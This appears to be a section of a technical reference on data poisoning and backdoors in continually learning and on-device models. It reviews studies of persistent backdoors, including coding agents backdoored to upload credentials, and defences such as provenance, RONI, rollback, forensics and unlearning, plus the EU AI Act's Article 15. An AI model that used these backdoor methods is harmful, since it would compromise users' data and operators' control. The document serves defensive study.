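| Infrequent | The number of poisoned tasks stays below a fixed limit, however large *T* is |
| Unbounded | *M* grows at least in proportion to *T* |
| Bounded | *M* grows more slowly than *T*, or not at all |
| Shifted | The changes have a non-zero average, so they push the model in some direction |
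| Non-shifted | The changes average zero, like random noise |

Recovery means that the expected error falls to zero as *T* grows. Suppose a model has one parameter, whose correct value is 10, and each clean task supplies the number 10. The learner keeps a running average that weights every task equally, like the growing average for face templates.

The next table gives the typical error at the end of a sequence of 100 tasks and a sequence of 10,000.

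| What the attacker does | Type | *T* = 100 | *T* = 10,000 | Guaranteed recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every task | Frequent, bounded, shifted | 1 | 1 | No |
| Randomly adds or subtracts √*T* in every task | Frequent, unbounded, non-shifted | 1 | 1 | No |
| Randomly adds or subtracts 1 in every task | Frequent, bounded, non-shifted | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Adds 10*T* to one task | Infrequent, unbounded, shifted | 10 | 10 | Yes, with detection |

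The proof for the first two rows uses a similar one-parameter model. Whatever regularisation the learner chooses, the final value is a weighted average of the starting value and the numbers from the tasks, with weights that add up to 1. If the attacker adds 1 to every number, the weighted average also rises by 1. The learner could reduce this rise by giving the starting value more weight, but it would then keep its initial error even without an attack.

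Random changes partly cancel out. They add *M* times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error. That sum is smallest, at 1/*T*, when all *T* weights are equal. The expected squared error is therefore at least *M*/*T*, which can't shrink to zero if *M* grows as fast as *T*.

In the last row, the running average doesn't recover by itself, but the huge change is easy to detect. However, a clean task may also move the model a lot when it corrects earlier damage, so judging tasks by the size of the movement can be misleading. Hu and Duan compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of older tasks, and discard both if the result is too large. For *K* poisoned tasks, the remaining squared error is roughly proportional to *K*²/*T*.

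The recovery guarantees assume a linear model, poisoned labels but clean inputs, and enough information across the tasks to learn every parameter. Hu and Duan proved the faster recovery from frequent, bounded noise only for a special case where the vulnerable directions stay the same. All tasks also share the same correct parameters, so the theory covers learning one thing from successive batches and doesn't explain how poison in one task makes a model forget another task.

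The negative result is also narrow, since the attacker in its proof poisons every task. Even without guaranteed recovery, the damage may not be serious. In the running-average example, adding 1 to one task in every hundred would leave a permanent error of just 0.01.

An operator also can't tell from a finite sequence which type of attack is under way, since ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be the start of a frequent attack or all of an infrequent one. Hu and Duan tested this case on image classifiers and treated it as infrequent. Their detector caught every attack and kept accuracy close to the level without poisoning. iCaRL did better than EWC in this test but much worse when the attacks were frequent, so the better method depends on how frequent the attacks will be, which the operator doesn't know.

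### Backdoors that outlast later tasks

Forgetting can also hinder an attacker, because new tasks may erase a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) traced three existing backdoors in an image classifier and found that they stopped working at the second, third and fourth tasks.

They then designed two backdoors to survive later training. In one, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training error for every task. In the other, the attacker controls the training of a single task and puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most to that task. These neurons change little during later tasks. In one test, a group of them changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Neurotoxin, an attack on federated learning, similarly hides a backdoor where later training has little effect.

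Guo and colleagues tested the single-task version on six continual-learning methods and three small image datasets. The attack success rate (the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's label) averaged about 90%, with a low of 82%. Both versions require control over training code or a training run, so an attacker who can only submit data couldn't carry them out.

The sequences had only five or ten tasks, so they were short for a system that learns for years. In one ten-task test, the backdoor's success rate fell by up to 1.4 percentage points per task. At that rate, a success rate of 90% would drop below 50% after about 29 tasks.

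### Evidence from larger models

The experiments on single-task poisoning used small networks trained from scratch on low-resolution images. A large pretrained model may be harder to damage. In Hu and Duan's tests, a pretrained image model in which only one added layer was trainable stayed more stable under attack than a small network trained from scratch. But the tests of the two models also used different datasets, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

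The evidence for language models is mainly about backdoors, and it makes the case for replay less clear. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a backdoor that made a 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse to classify the sentiment of a text when the prompt contained a trigger. They fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data, then on programming and maths. The table compares three ways of doing that last stage. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts that produced the refusal.

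| Method | Attack success | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all parameters on new data only | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Also replay clean sentiment data | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freeze some parameters | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Clean replay protected the other tasks in Pawlak and colleagues' study, but in Cui and colleagues' study it preserved the backdoor along with the sentiment task, because they had chosen a trigger for which ordinary sentiment training changes the model in much the same direction as the backdoor training. An ordinary rare-word backdoor in the same model fell from 46% to zero after the clean sentiment stage. Replay is therefore a good defence against accidental forgetting and simple poisoning, but it doesn't remove a backdoor designed to be reinforced by the replayed training.

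Adapters may also help a backdoor last, because they leave the base model unchanged. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes an attack on models that process both text and images. The attack ties the trigger to internal features that adapter training is unlikely to alter.

The largest models in this group of studies are coding agents with 3 to 30 billion parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave these agents a backdoor that made them upload a file of passwords and other credentials, then trained them further with clean supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured attack success as the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent produced the upload command.

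| Model and backdoor | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, strengthened to last | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, strengthened to last | – | 37% | 36% |

As in the small image networks, ordinary backdoors faded and specially designed ones lasted much better. Most of the fading happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. Zhan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened the backdoor. In a second test of the 30-billion-parameter model, for example, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12%, though with 100 test cases that increase could be chance.

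The 30-billion-parameter result is also weak evidence about stealthy attacks. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of programming problems, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7% before the developer began training it. A developer who ran that benchmark on both models would have had an obvious reason to reject the poisoned one.

An agent can also learn continually by storing notes on past work, without changing its parameters. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested such an agent for use on devices. Poisoned notes succeeded about 80% of the time when the agent ranked notes only by usefulness. The rate fell to zero when it also checked where each note came from and whether it read like an instruction.

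## Ways to check, limit and reverse an update

A defence against poisoning tends to work only at the stage it was designed for. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. An operator therefore needs checks at several stages of each update, and a way to reverse the update if they all fail.

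In one hypothetical case, a company retrains its spam filter every week on 10,000 new messages. Starting in week 7, an attacker reports 10 prize scams a week as "not spam", each containing the same nonsense word. As in the earlier example, 29 such reports are enough to let future scams with that word into the inbox.

### Where the data came from

The company's first safeguard is a record of *provenance*, meaning where everything in the update came from. For each message, the record includes the account that sent it, the account that labelled it and the date. For the model, it includes the starting checkpoint, the dataset and the version of the training code. Vassilev and colleagues suggest combining provenance with integrity attestation, which is proof that nobody has since changed the data.

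That proof can be a *digital signature*, a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. If someone edits the weight of "prize" in a signed filter, the check fails.

A signature shows who approved an update, but not that the update is harmless. The false reports come from real accounts, so an accurate record will show that real users sent them. In federated learning, a malicious client can sign a poisoned update with its own valid key, and a server that adds a backdoor to the finished model can sign the result. Even an honest client will sign corrupted parameters without detecting the change if an attacker has flipped bits in its memory.

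An attacker who can't forge a signature might instead deliver an old, vulnerable model that still has a valid one. A device can prevent this by refusing any version number lower than its current one. But that rule also blocks a legitimate return to an earlier model, so the operator has to sign the restored model again under a higher number.

### Screening the data and limiting its effect

Some poisoned data is easy to spot. A word count would have caught the attack that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their 204 poisoned emails were 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as the entire original dataset. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adjust the emails to get past such a check.

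Screening works best when poison makes up a large share of the data, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They also cite the more basic limitation that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, the nonsense word could be the name of a new supplier, and ten users moving that supplier's messages out of the spam folder would look just like the attack.

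The company can also limit how much any data can change the model. Clipping and robust aggregation do this in federated learning, and confidence thresholds do it for classifiers that learn from their own predictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe another option, splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose the company uses a fixed rule to divide its messages among 101 small filters. Each message trains only one filter, so a poisoned message can change at most one vote. If 80 filters vote "spam" and 21 vote "not spam", an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned messages to reverse the result. In practice the attacker would need many more, because a single false report barely changes a filter. However, each filter learns from about 1% of the data, which will usually make it less accurate.

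### Acceptance tests and what they miss

Before releasing the new filter, the company tests it on a clean holdout of 1,000 messages. Suppose the old filter classifies 90% of them correctly. The *standard error*, which measures how much that figure would typically vary between random samples of this size, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

A 10-point drop is more than ten times the standard error, so the company can rule out chance. A 2-point drop is harder to judge from the two accuracy figures alone, so it helps to compare the old and new filters' errors on the same messages. Suppose the new filter gets 30 messages wrong that the old one got right, and gets 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no real difference, these two numbers should be about equal. The difference of 20 is more than three times its standard error (√40, or about 6.3),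 so the new filter is very probably worse.

The backdoor causes no drop on the holdout messages because none of them contains the nonsense word, and adding more messages without the word wouldn't reveal it. In larger models a backdoor may have small side effects, but a change the size of the average test-score change in *PoisonForge* would be only about one standard error in this example.

Gradual damage can also get through if the company compares each version only with the previous one. A loss of half a point a week looks like chance each time but adds up to 10 points in 20 weeks, so the company should also compare each new filter with a fixed older version. It needs to collect the holdout separately from the update data, or the same attacker may poison both.

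Nelson and colleagues proposed testing individual examples as well as the finished model. Their method, *Reject on Negative Impact* (RONI), measures what happens when the filter learns from one extra message:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from a pool of existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
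4. Repeat with five random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if it does too much harm.

The training sets are kept tiny because one message among 10,000 would have no visible effect. In the experiment, each attack message padded with ordinary words made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average. Ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors, so a limit between those numbers caught all of these attack messages with no false alarms.

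The experiment found no false alarms, but it used only 120 ordinary spam messages, so the true rate could still be about 2.5%. RONI also has to train five extra filters for every message it checks. This takes little compute for a spam filter that mostly counts words, but far too much for a large language model.

RONI failed against Nelson and colleagues' focused attack, which blocks one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The poisoned messages contain words the attacker expects in the bid, and few test messages use those words. Like the holdout test, RONI therefore misses damage to inputs that its test messages don't represent. An operator can reduce this problem by adding test cases where mistakes would be serious, such as bids from known suppliers, but can't add a trigger that nobody on the team knows about.

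### Release and monitoring

The company can release the new filter to a small share of mailboxes first. This limits the harm from an availability attack that the tests missed, but gives little evidence of whether the filter has a backdoor, which does nothing until the attacker uses it.

It would be more useful to keep an older filter running alongside the new one and examine the messages they disagree on. When the attacker starts sending scams with the nonsense word, the old filter will mark them as spam and the new one won't. The scams will appear together on the list of disagreements, with an unusual word in common. For this to work, the company has to run both filters on every message, and the older one must date from before the poisoning.

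### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

Suppose the company notices the scams in week 12 and has saved a copy of the filter every week. It can run one of the scams through those copies to see when the behaviour began. The scores below assume that honest reports have kept the weight of "prize" at 2.0.

| Checkpoint | False reports so far | Score of a prize scam with the nonsense word | Where the scam lands |
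|---|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 0 | 2.00 | Spam folder |
| Week 7 | 10 | 1.17 | Spam folder |
| Week 8 | 20 | 0.47 | Spam folder |
| Week 9 | 30 | −0.08 | Inbox |

The filter first fails in week 9, but the last clean checkpoint is from week 6. The week 8 checkpoint was already trained on two-thirds of the poisoned data, so if the company restored it, the attacker would need only nine more reports to make the filter fail again. To choose the right checkpoint, the company has to know when the poisoning began, which may be well before the damage became visible.

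The company also needs to have kept that checkpoint. If it saved only the last four versions, all of them would have the backdoor. Frequent releases make this worse. With a new model every five hours, as at Cursor, a problem that takes two days to notice affects nine or ten versions. Storage need not be an obstacle for adapters. A year of weekly copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about 830 gigabytes. A year of weekly copies of an adapter with 3.41 million parameters takes about 0.35 gigabytes, plus one copy of the base model.

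The company must also restore everything else the update changed, such as stored face templates, normalisation statistics or replay examples, because these may reintroduce the poison. It has to block the attacker's accounts and then retrain the week 6 filter on the later messages, leaving out the false reports, or it will lose six weeks of legitimate learning.

### Tracing the poison

*Poison forensics* starts from a known failure and works back to the training examples that caused it. Vassilev and colleagues present it as an extra layer of defence against attacks that get past the others. In the spam filter example, the company can search its records for "not spam" reports on messages containing the nonsense word. This finds all 30 reports, the accounts that made them and the date of the first one.

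No single parameter in a neural network corresponds to the trigger, so finding the poisoned examples requires measuring each example's effect. An *influence function* estimates how much a particular prediction would change if one example had been missing from training. A simplified version compares two gradients: the direction in which the training example pushed the parameters, and the direction that makes the bad prediction more likely. The examples whose two directions match most closely are the most likely to be poisoned. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find and remove poison.

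Forensics needs at least one example of the bad behaviour, so it can't trace a backdoor that nobody has used. It also needs the training data. A company that deletes users' messages for privacy after each update may be able to restore an old checkpoint but not tell which one is clean.

### Removing the poison's influence

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the effect of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the result is the model that training without those examples would have produced. Researchers developed unlearning largely for privacy, where the operator knows exactly whose data to remove, but after a poisoning attack the operator may have found only some of the poison.

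Even full retraining is unreliable, because any poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). Finding most of the poison may not be enough. Suppose an attacker put 200 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000, and the operator found 180 of them. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results gives an attack success rate of about 50% for the remaining 20.

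Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method to remove a trigger using only part of the poisoned data. It lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

More recent results are mixed, even when the operator has found all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier poisoned with backdoors and with wrongly labelled images. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not when removing 5,000. Across the tests, success depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings, so a method that removes one kind of poison may not remove another.

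Attackers can target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit data designed to make some unlearning methods much slower, and later ask the operator to delete it. This wastes the operator's computing time without necessarily making the model less accurate.

If the operator has a clean checkpoint and a reliable list of the poisoned data, retraining from that checkpoint is the safer choice. For the spam filter, this means repeating six weekly updates. Unlearning makes more sense when the last clean checkpoint is very old or retraining would cost too much, and fine-tuning on clean data is another option. Whichever method is used, the operator should test the repaired model on the inputs that exposed the attack as well as on the ordinary holdout set.

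### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will make some of these precautions legal duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. A bank's federated credit-risk model would probably count as high-risk, while an ordinary spam filter or phone keyboard would not.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. Two of its more specific duties matter for models that keep changing.

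If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. A classifier that trains on its own predictions has this kind of loop. The article also mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness, and these could include a saved checkpoint.

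Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning.

The article defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A backdoored base model fits the second definition. A malicious client's update in federated learning doesn't clearly fit either, although it counts as model poisoning in this reference. This probably doesn't create a loophole, because the general duty to resist attacks still applies. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also read the list of attacks as non-exhaustive in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. But a provider who used the list as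 a checklist could overlook malicious client updates.

Nolte and colleagues also find that the wording is stricter about accidents than attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. The article explicitly requires organisational measures only for robustness. This omission is odd because defending against poisoning depends partly on organisational decisions, such as who may approve an update and how long to keep old checkpoints.

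None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

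The amendments also let some connected products meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This would cover the duty to address poisoning, but apparently not the duty to address feedback loops, which is a robustness requirement.

Providers still lack detailed guidance on what counts as enough protection, including which poisoning tests would satisfy Article 15. The EU planned to supply this guidance through technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they had published only one standard by then, on quality management.

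## Which results carry over to fine-tuning inside devices

The company with the spam filter had staff, servers and old messages it could use to check each update. A phone or sensor that fine-tunes its own model usually has only its owner's recent data, and nobody inspects the result. But attackers can't easily add examples to data that stays on somebody else's device. An attack that works on a company's dataset may therefore be easier, harder or impossible on a device.

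### What devices could train in late 2026

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained personal adapters for a language model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. To fit the model into memory, they used *quantisation*, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. They froze the quantised model and trained a LoRA adapter of width 8. For a user with 405 product reviews, three passes over the reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. For a user with 987 reviews, training drained a full battery before finishing.

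The adapters trained on phones were as good as ones trained on a server. In predicting which tag a user would give a film, the two differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The user histories for this task were much shorter, with a median of 36 films, and training took a median of three minutes. If training on a phone works this well with clean records, it will probably work as well with poisoned ones.

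This is still a research prototype. The training app had to stay open with the screen on, and iOS shut it down if it used more than about 6 GB of memory. Geyko and colleagues write that the language models that come with phones have the same parameters for every user and don't learn from their owners' data. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) say in *Heirloom* that phones do load adapters, but that vendors and app developers train them in advance.

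*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for Android that can train either an adapter or a whole small language model. The paper demonstrates the tool with a health assistant that learns from its owner's sleep, heart rate and activity records. It also reviews 13 earlier methods for fine-tuning language models on private data, of which only two had run on phones, seven only in simulation, and four on developer boards or PCs.

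Much smaller devices can train models too. *BioTrain* (2026) fine-tuned a whole network for brain signals on a microcontroller, a tiny low-power computer, using 200 samples per session, 0.67 MB of working memory and less than 50 milliwatts. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) presents a system that estimates distances from camera images and saves memory by retraining only one block of its network. These systems are also prototypes. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes running a finished model on such chips as standard practice, but says that training one there "remains a major challenge".

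Commercial products learn in narrower ways. Face ID updates its stored templates, and Gboard trains on people's phones and merges the results on a server. Attacks on templates and federated keyboards therefore target update mechanisms already in use, whereas personal language-model adapters so far exist mainly in research.

### What to ask of a laboratory result

Seven questions help to decide whether a published attack would work on a particular device. The right-hand column answers them for the iPhone adapter.

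| Question | The 405-record iPhone adapter |
|---|---|
| Does the update channel exist? | Only in a prototype |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Perhaps, by sending things the owner keeps or through a malicious app |
| How much data does it learn from? | 405 records, three times each |
| Which parameters can change? | An adapter attached to two matrices in each of 36 layers |
| At what precision? | The frozen model has 4 bits per parameter |
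| Does the change last? | Until somebody deletes, retrains or replaces the adapter |
| Whom does it harm? | One owner, and anyone who relies on the model's answers |

Access is probably the most important question for personal language models. In the iPhone experiment, each record pairs a review with the rating its author gave. A model that learned to draft emails would train on incoming messages paired with the owner's replies, so a stranger could write only the message in each pair.

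The label limit described earlier therefore applies to the stranger, who controls the prompt but not the answer. Most of the fine-tuning attacks on language models above assume that the attacker writes both. An attacker could get around this limit by using an app that writes false records into the history or by borrowing the unlocked phone. They could also try to provoke a particular kind of reply, but they would have to do it dozens of times.

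### Forty poisoned records or 250?

Researchers report the amount of poison as either a rate or a count, and the two can mean very different attacks on a device that holds few records. In a history of 405 records, a 10% poisoning rate is about 40 records. But 250 poisoned documents, the best-known figure from Souly and colleagues, would make up 62% of that history if they replaced honest records, or 38% if the attacker added them.

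The next table converts several results both ways.

| Result | Poison in the experiment | Same rate in 405 records | Same count as a share of 405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B answers harmful questions 80% of the time | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 12 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo switches to German over 80% of the time | 50 to 90 of 1,000 (5% to 9%) | 20 to 36 | 12% to 22% |
| Customer service agent leaks data 97% of the time | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 10 | 25% |
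| Web agent leaks data 99% of the time | 454 of about 45,000 (1%) | 4 | More than the whole history |
| Models trained from scratch produce gibberish | 250 documents (0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens) | Less than 1 | 62% |

The last row comes from pretraining and is a poor guide to fine-tuning on a phone. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the entire 405-record history. Adding 250 records of ordinary length would also increase the energy used for training from about half a battery charge to about three-quarters.

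For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned records is a better guide than their share of the dataset, since the number needed hardly depends on the dataset's size. Extending the formula from Souly and colleagues slightly below the smallest dataset they tested gives 16 poisoned records for a 50% success rate with 405 records, and 29 for 80%. This is 4% to 7% of everything the phone learns from. A small history therefore doesn't much reduce the number of poisoned records an attacker needs, and it makes them far more conspicuous. For the typical film-tagging user, with 36 records, 29 poisoned ones would be most of the history.

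*AutoBackdoor* (2025) shows how much it can matter whether poisoning is measured by count or by rate. It compared five ways of poisoning Llama 8B to give biased recommendations, using datasets of 1,000 examples. Success rates ranged from 58% to 78% with 50 poisoned examples, and from 77% to 98% with 100. Forty poisoned records on a phone are close to the first case by count but match the second by rate, at 10%. Because all the datasets were the same size, the experiment can't show whether count or rate is the better predictor of success.

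The phone's training procedure also differs from the one behind the formula. The phone trains on one record at a time and goes through the history three times, so 40 poisoned records produce 120 poisoned training steps. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive steps containing poison matters, which would help the attacker here. But the phone's learning rate was a fifth of the one they used for Llama, and lower rates require more poison. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger on a phone.

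### Adapters and low precision

Limiting training to a narrow adapter seems to help against backdoors but not against every kind of poison. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA, which trains such an adapter, with full fine-tuning, mainly on BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model trained to classify text. When the poisoned examples contained a trigger, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some datasets. When the researchers flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning.

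Their explanation is that a narrow adapter can change the model in fewer independent ways. This makes it harder to add a backdoor, which requires the model to treat the same text differently with and without the trigger. Random wrong labels don't require this, and a narrow adapter has less capacity to fit them without harming its other predictions. On one dataset, label flipping did much more damage when the adapter's width was below 16. The iPhone adapter had a width of 8, so it may resist backdoors fairly well but be more easily damaged by wrong labels.

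This is an inference from results on small classifiers, and a narrow adapter does not guarantee protection. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a single adapter of width 1.

The evidence on whether lower precision weakens backdoors is mixed. In *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters to write database queries, with a backdoor that made the models add a command to delete a table. They then loaded each model at full, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Lower precision made little difference to Llama 2, but it reduced the attack's success on Code Llama, particularly at 4 bits.

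A phone instead quantises the base model first and then trains the adapter on it, so the adapter can compensate for the rounding. Hussain and colleagues also poisoned half of nearly 63,000 examples, a far stronger attack than anyone could mount on a user's personal history.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) comes closer to fine-tuning inside a device. Its adapters contained eleven backdoor patterns and were trained on models already quantized to 4 bits, two of which had 3 billion parameters. Training ran on a single cloud processor, but since phone-trained adapters closely match server-trained ones, the hardware probably matters less than the amount of data.

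Quantising a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor it already has. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) edited backdoors directly into the parameters of models that process images and text. Quantising these models either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's ordinary answers. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits.

Nobody appears to have published a test that poisons an adapter during training on a phone. This reference's evidence for other devices is also indirect. The keyboard attacks ran on simulated clients with text from Reddit, and the voice attacks poisoned the developer's training data rather than anything an assistant learned from its owner. Vassilev and colleagues' drifting plant detector is an illustration rather than an experiment. None of the attacks ran on a vehicle's own learning system. The claims below about such products are therefore inferences.

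### The eight cases

In the next table, "carries over" means that the attack's mechanism should work on a device, though the success rate may differ.

| Case | Main result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face templates | Doctored photos gradually move a template towards the attacker | Carries over | Products already learn from accepted photos, and the attacker only needs the camera |
| Classifiers that adapt to inputs | One person's images cause errors on other people's | In part | A private phone has no strangers' images in its batches, but a camera in a public place does |
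| Federated learning | Malicious clients plant backdoors that persist after they leave, even with clipping | Carries over | The clients are devices, and the shared model reaches every user |
| Federated adapters | A harmful adapter gets past separate checks on its two matrices | Untested | The arithmetic is the same on phones, but the experiments simulated about ten clients |
| Fine-tuning datasets | A few dozen examples plant a backdoor, almost regardless of dataset size | In part | A few dozen is a large share of one history, and the owner usually writes the answers |
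| User ratings | One user's ratings change a model that others use | Doesn't apply | A personal model learns only from its owner's ratings |
| Poisoned base models | Harmful behaviour survives clean fine-tuning or appears because of it | In part | A frozen base keeps its backdoor, but adapters weaken the dormant attack |
| Sequences of tasks | Poison in one task damages others | Untested | The experiments trained small networks from scratch and had no device's limits |

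**Cameras in public places.** A doorbell camera or a car may have its own copy of the model, but strangers can still walk into view. If the device adapts to batches of successive frames, a stranger's patterned object could appear in the same batch as somebody else's face. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack requires this kind of shared batch, but their attacker submits digital images with carefully chosen pixels. A printed pattern would have to work from different angles and in different light.

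**Personal data with a shared first stage.** In the iPhone experiment, a server first trained a *task adapter* on many users' records to predict ratings in general, and the researchers merged it into the base model. The phone then trained a personal adapter on top. The finding that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size, applies much more directly to the server stage, where the dataset is large and an attacker can be one contributor among thousands. Poison in that stage would also reach every phone, so an attacker who could choose would do better to target the task adapter than one person's history.

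**Base models.** Most phone owners don't choose their base model, so an attacker would have to compromise the vendor or persuade an app developer to include a poisoned open-weight model. An ordinary backdoor would then have a good chance of surviving adapter training, though it could weaken when the model runs, because the adapter's effect is added to the base model's.

The dormant attack by Gloaguen and colleagues should do worse, because training only an adapter greatly weakened its advertising version. Storing the model in 4-bit form also exposed the advertising before any fine-tuning, when a vendor could notice it by testing the 4-bit version. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that exploit vendors who test at full precision and quantise afterwards. An attacker who knew the phone's storage format could also prepare a dormant attack for it.

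**Ratings.** This conclusion would change if the phone sent its owner's ratings to a server that trains a shared model. The attack would then be the same as the one described for chatbots. Someone who borrowed the phone could also approve bad suggestions, but they would need repeated access and would harm only one person.

**Task sequences.** A microcontroller that retrains its whole network in each session resembles the continual-learning experiments more than a phone does. It may have little room to store old samples, and replaying them protected the other tasks in those experiments. Pawlak and colleagues' attacker had to corrupt every image in half of a task's classes. With 200 samples per session, this could mean about 100 samples, and someone who could interfere with the sensor for one session could corrupt them all. A phone that has kept its whole history can avoid the problem by training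 a new adapter on all of it each time.

### Would Heirloom copy the poison?

A personal adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. When the vendor replaces that model, the phone may have to discard the adapter, along with any poison in it. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Poison in a personal adapter might therefore last only a few months.

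Heirloom, their system from November 2026, is meant to preserve the owner's personalisation when a new model replaces the old one. It runs the old personal model on a set of prompts and records the answers, then trains an adapter for the new model to give the same answers. For a task with fixed options, such as 15 film tags, it copies the probability the old model gives each option. The phone doesn't need the owner's original choices, which it may have deleted for privacy.

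Heirloom worked well on film tags. Across three upgrades, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +1.9 percentage points, while starting again with the vendor's adapter lowered it by 12 to 15 points. Chen and colleagues note that Heirloom "tends to retain both correct and incorrect decisions", whereas retraining on the owner's choices corrects more of the old mistakes.

They didn't include a poisoned adapter in their main experiments, so whether Heirloom would copy poison is a matter of inference. The answer probably depends on the type of poison and on where the prompts come from:

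| Prompts | Poison that affects ordinary answers | Backdoor with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's stored inputs | Probably copied | Probably copied if some stored inputs contain the trigger |
| Public prompts from the vendor | Probably copied, perhaps more weakly | Probably lost |
| Prompts written by the new model | Probably copied, perhaps more weakly | Probably lost |

Suppose 40 of the 405 records contain a trigger, and the phone keeps a random 128 of its inputs, the default limit. About 13 of those will contain the trigger. The old model will probably give the attacker's answer to them, and Heirloom will train the new adapter to repeat it. Thirteen is below the 16 that the formula gives for a 50% success rate, but Heirloom goes through its prompts eight times, so the new adapter might still learn the backdoor.

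Heirloom's own quality check wouldn't catch poison copied from the old adapter. Heirloom can't measure accuracy without the owner's choices, so it sets the training length by measuring how closely the new adapter agrees with the old one on held-out prompts, and copying the poison faithfully would improve that score.

Deleting suspicious records before the upgrade wouldn't be enough either, because the old adapter has already learned from them and they may still affect its responses to other prompts. If the phone still had the owner's choices, it could remove the bad records and retrain on the rest, but Heirloom protects privacy by not keeping those choices.

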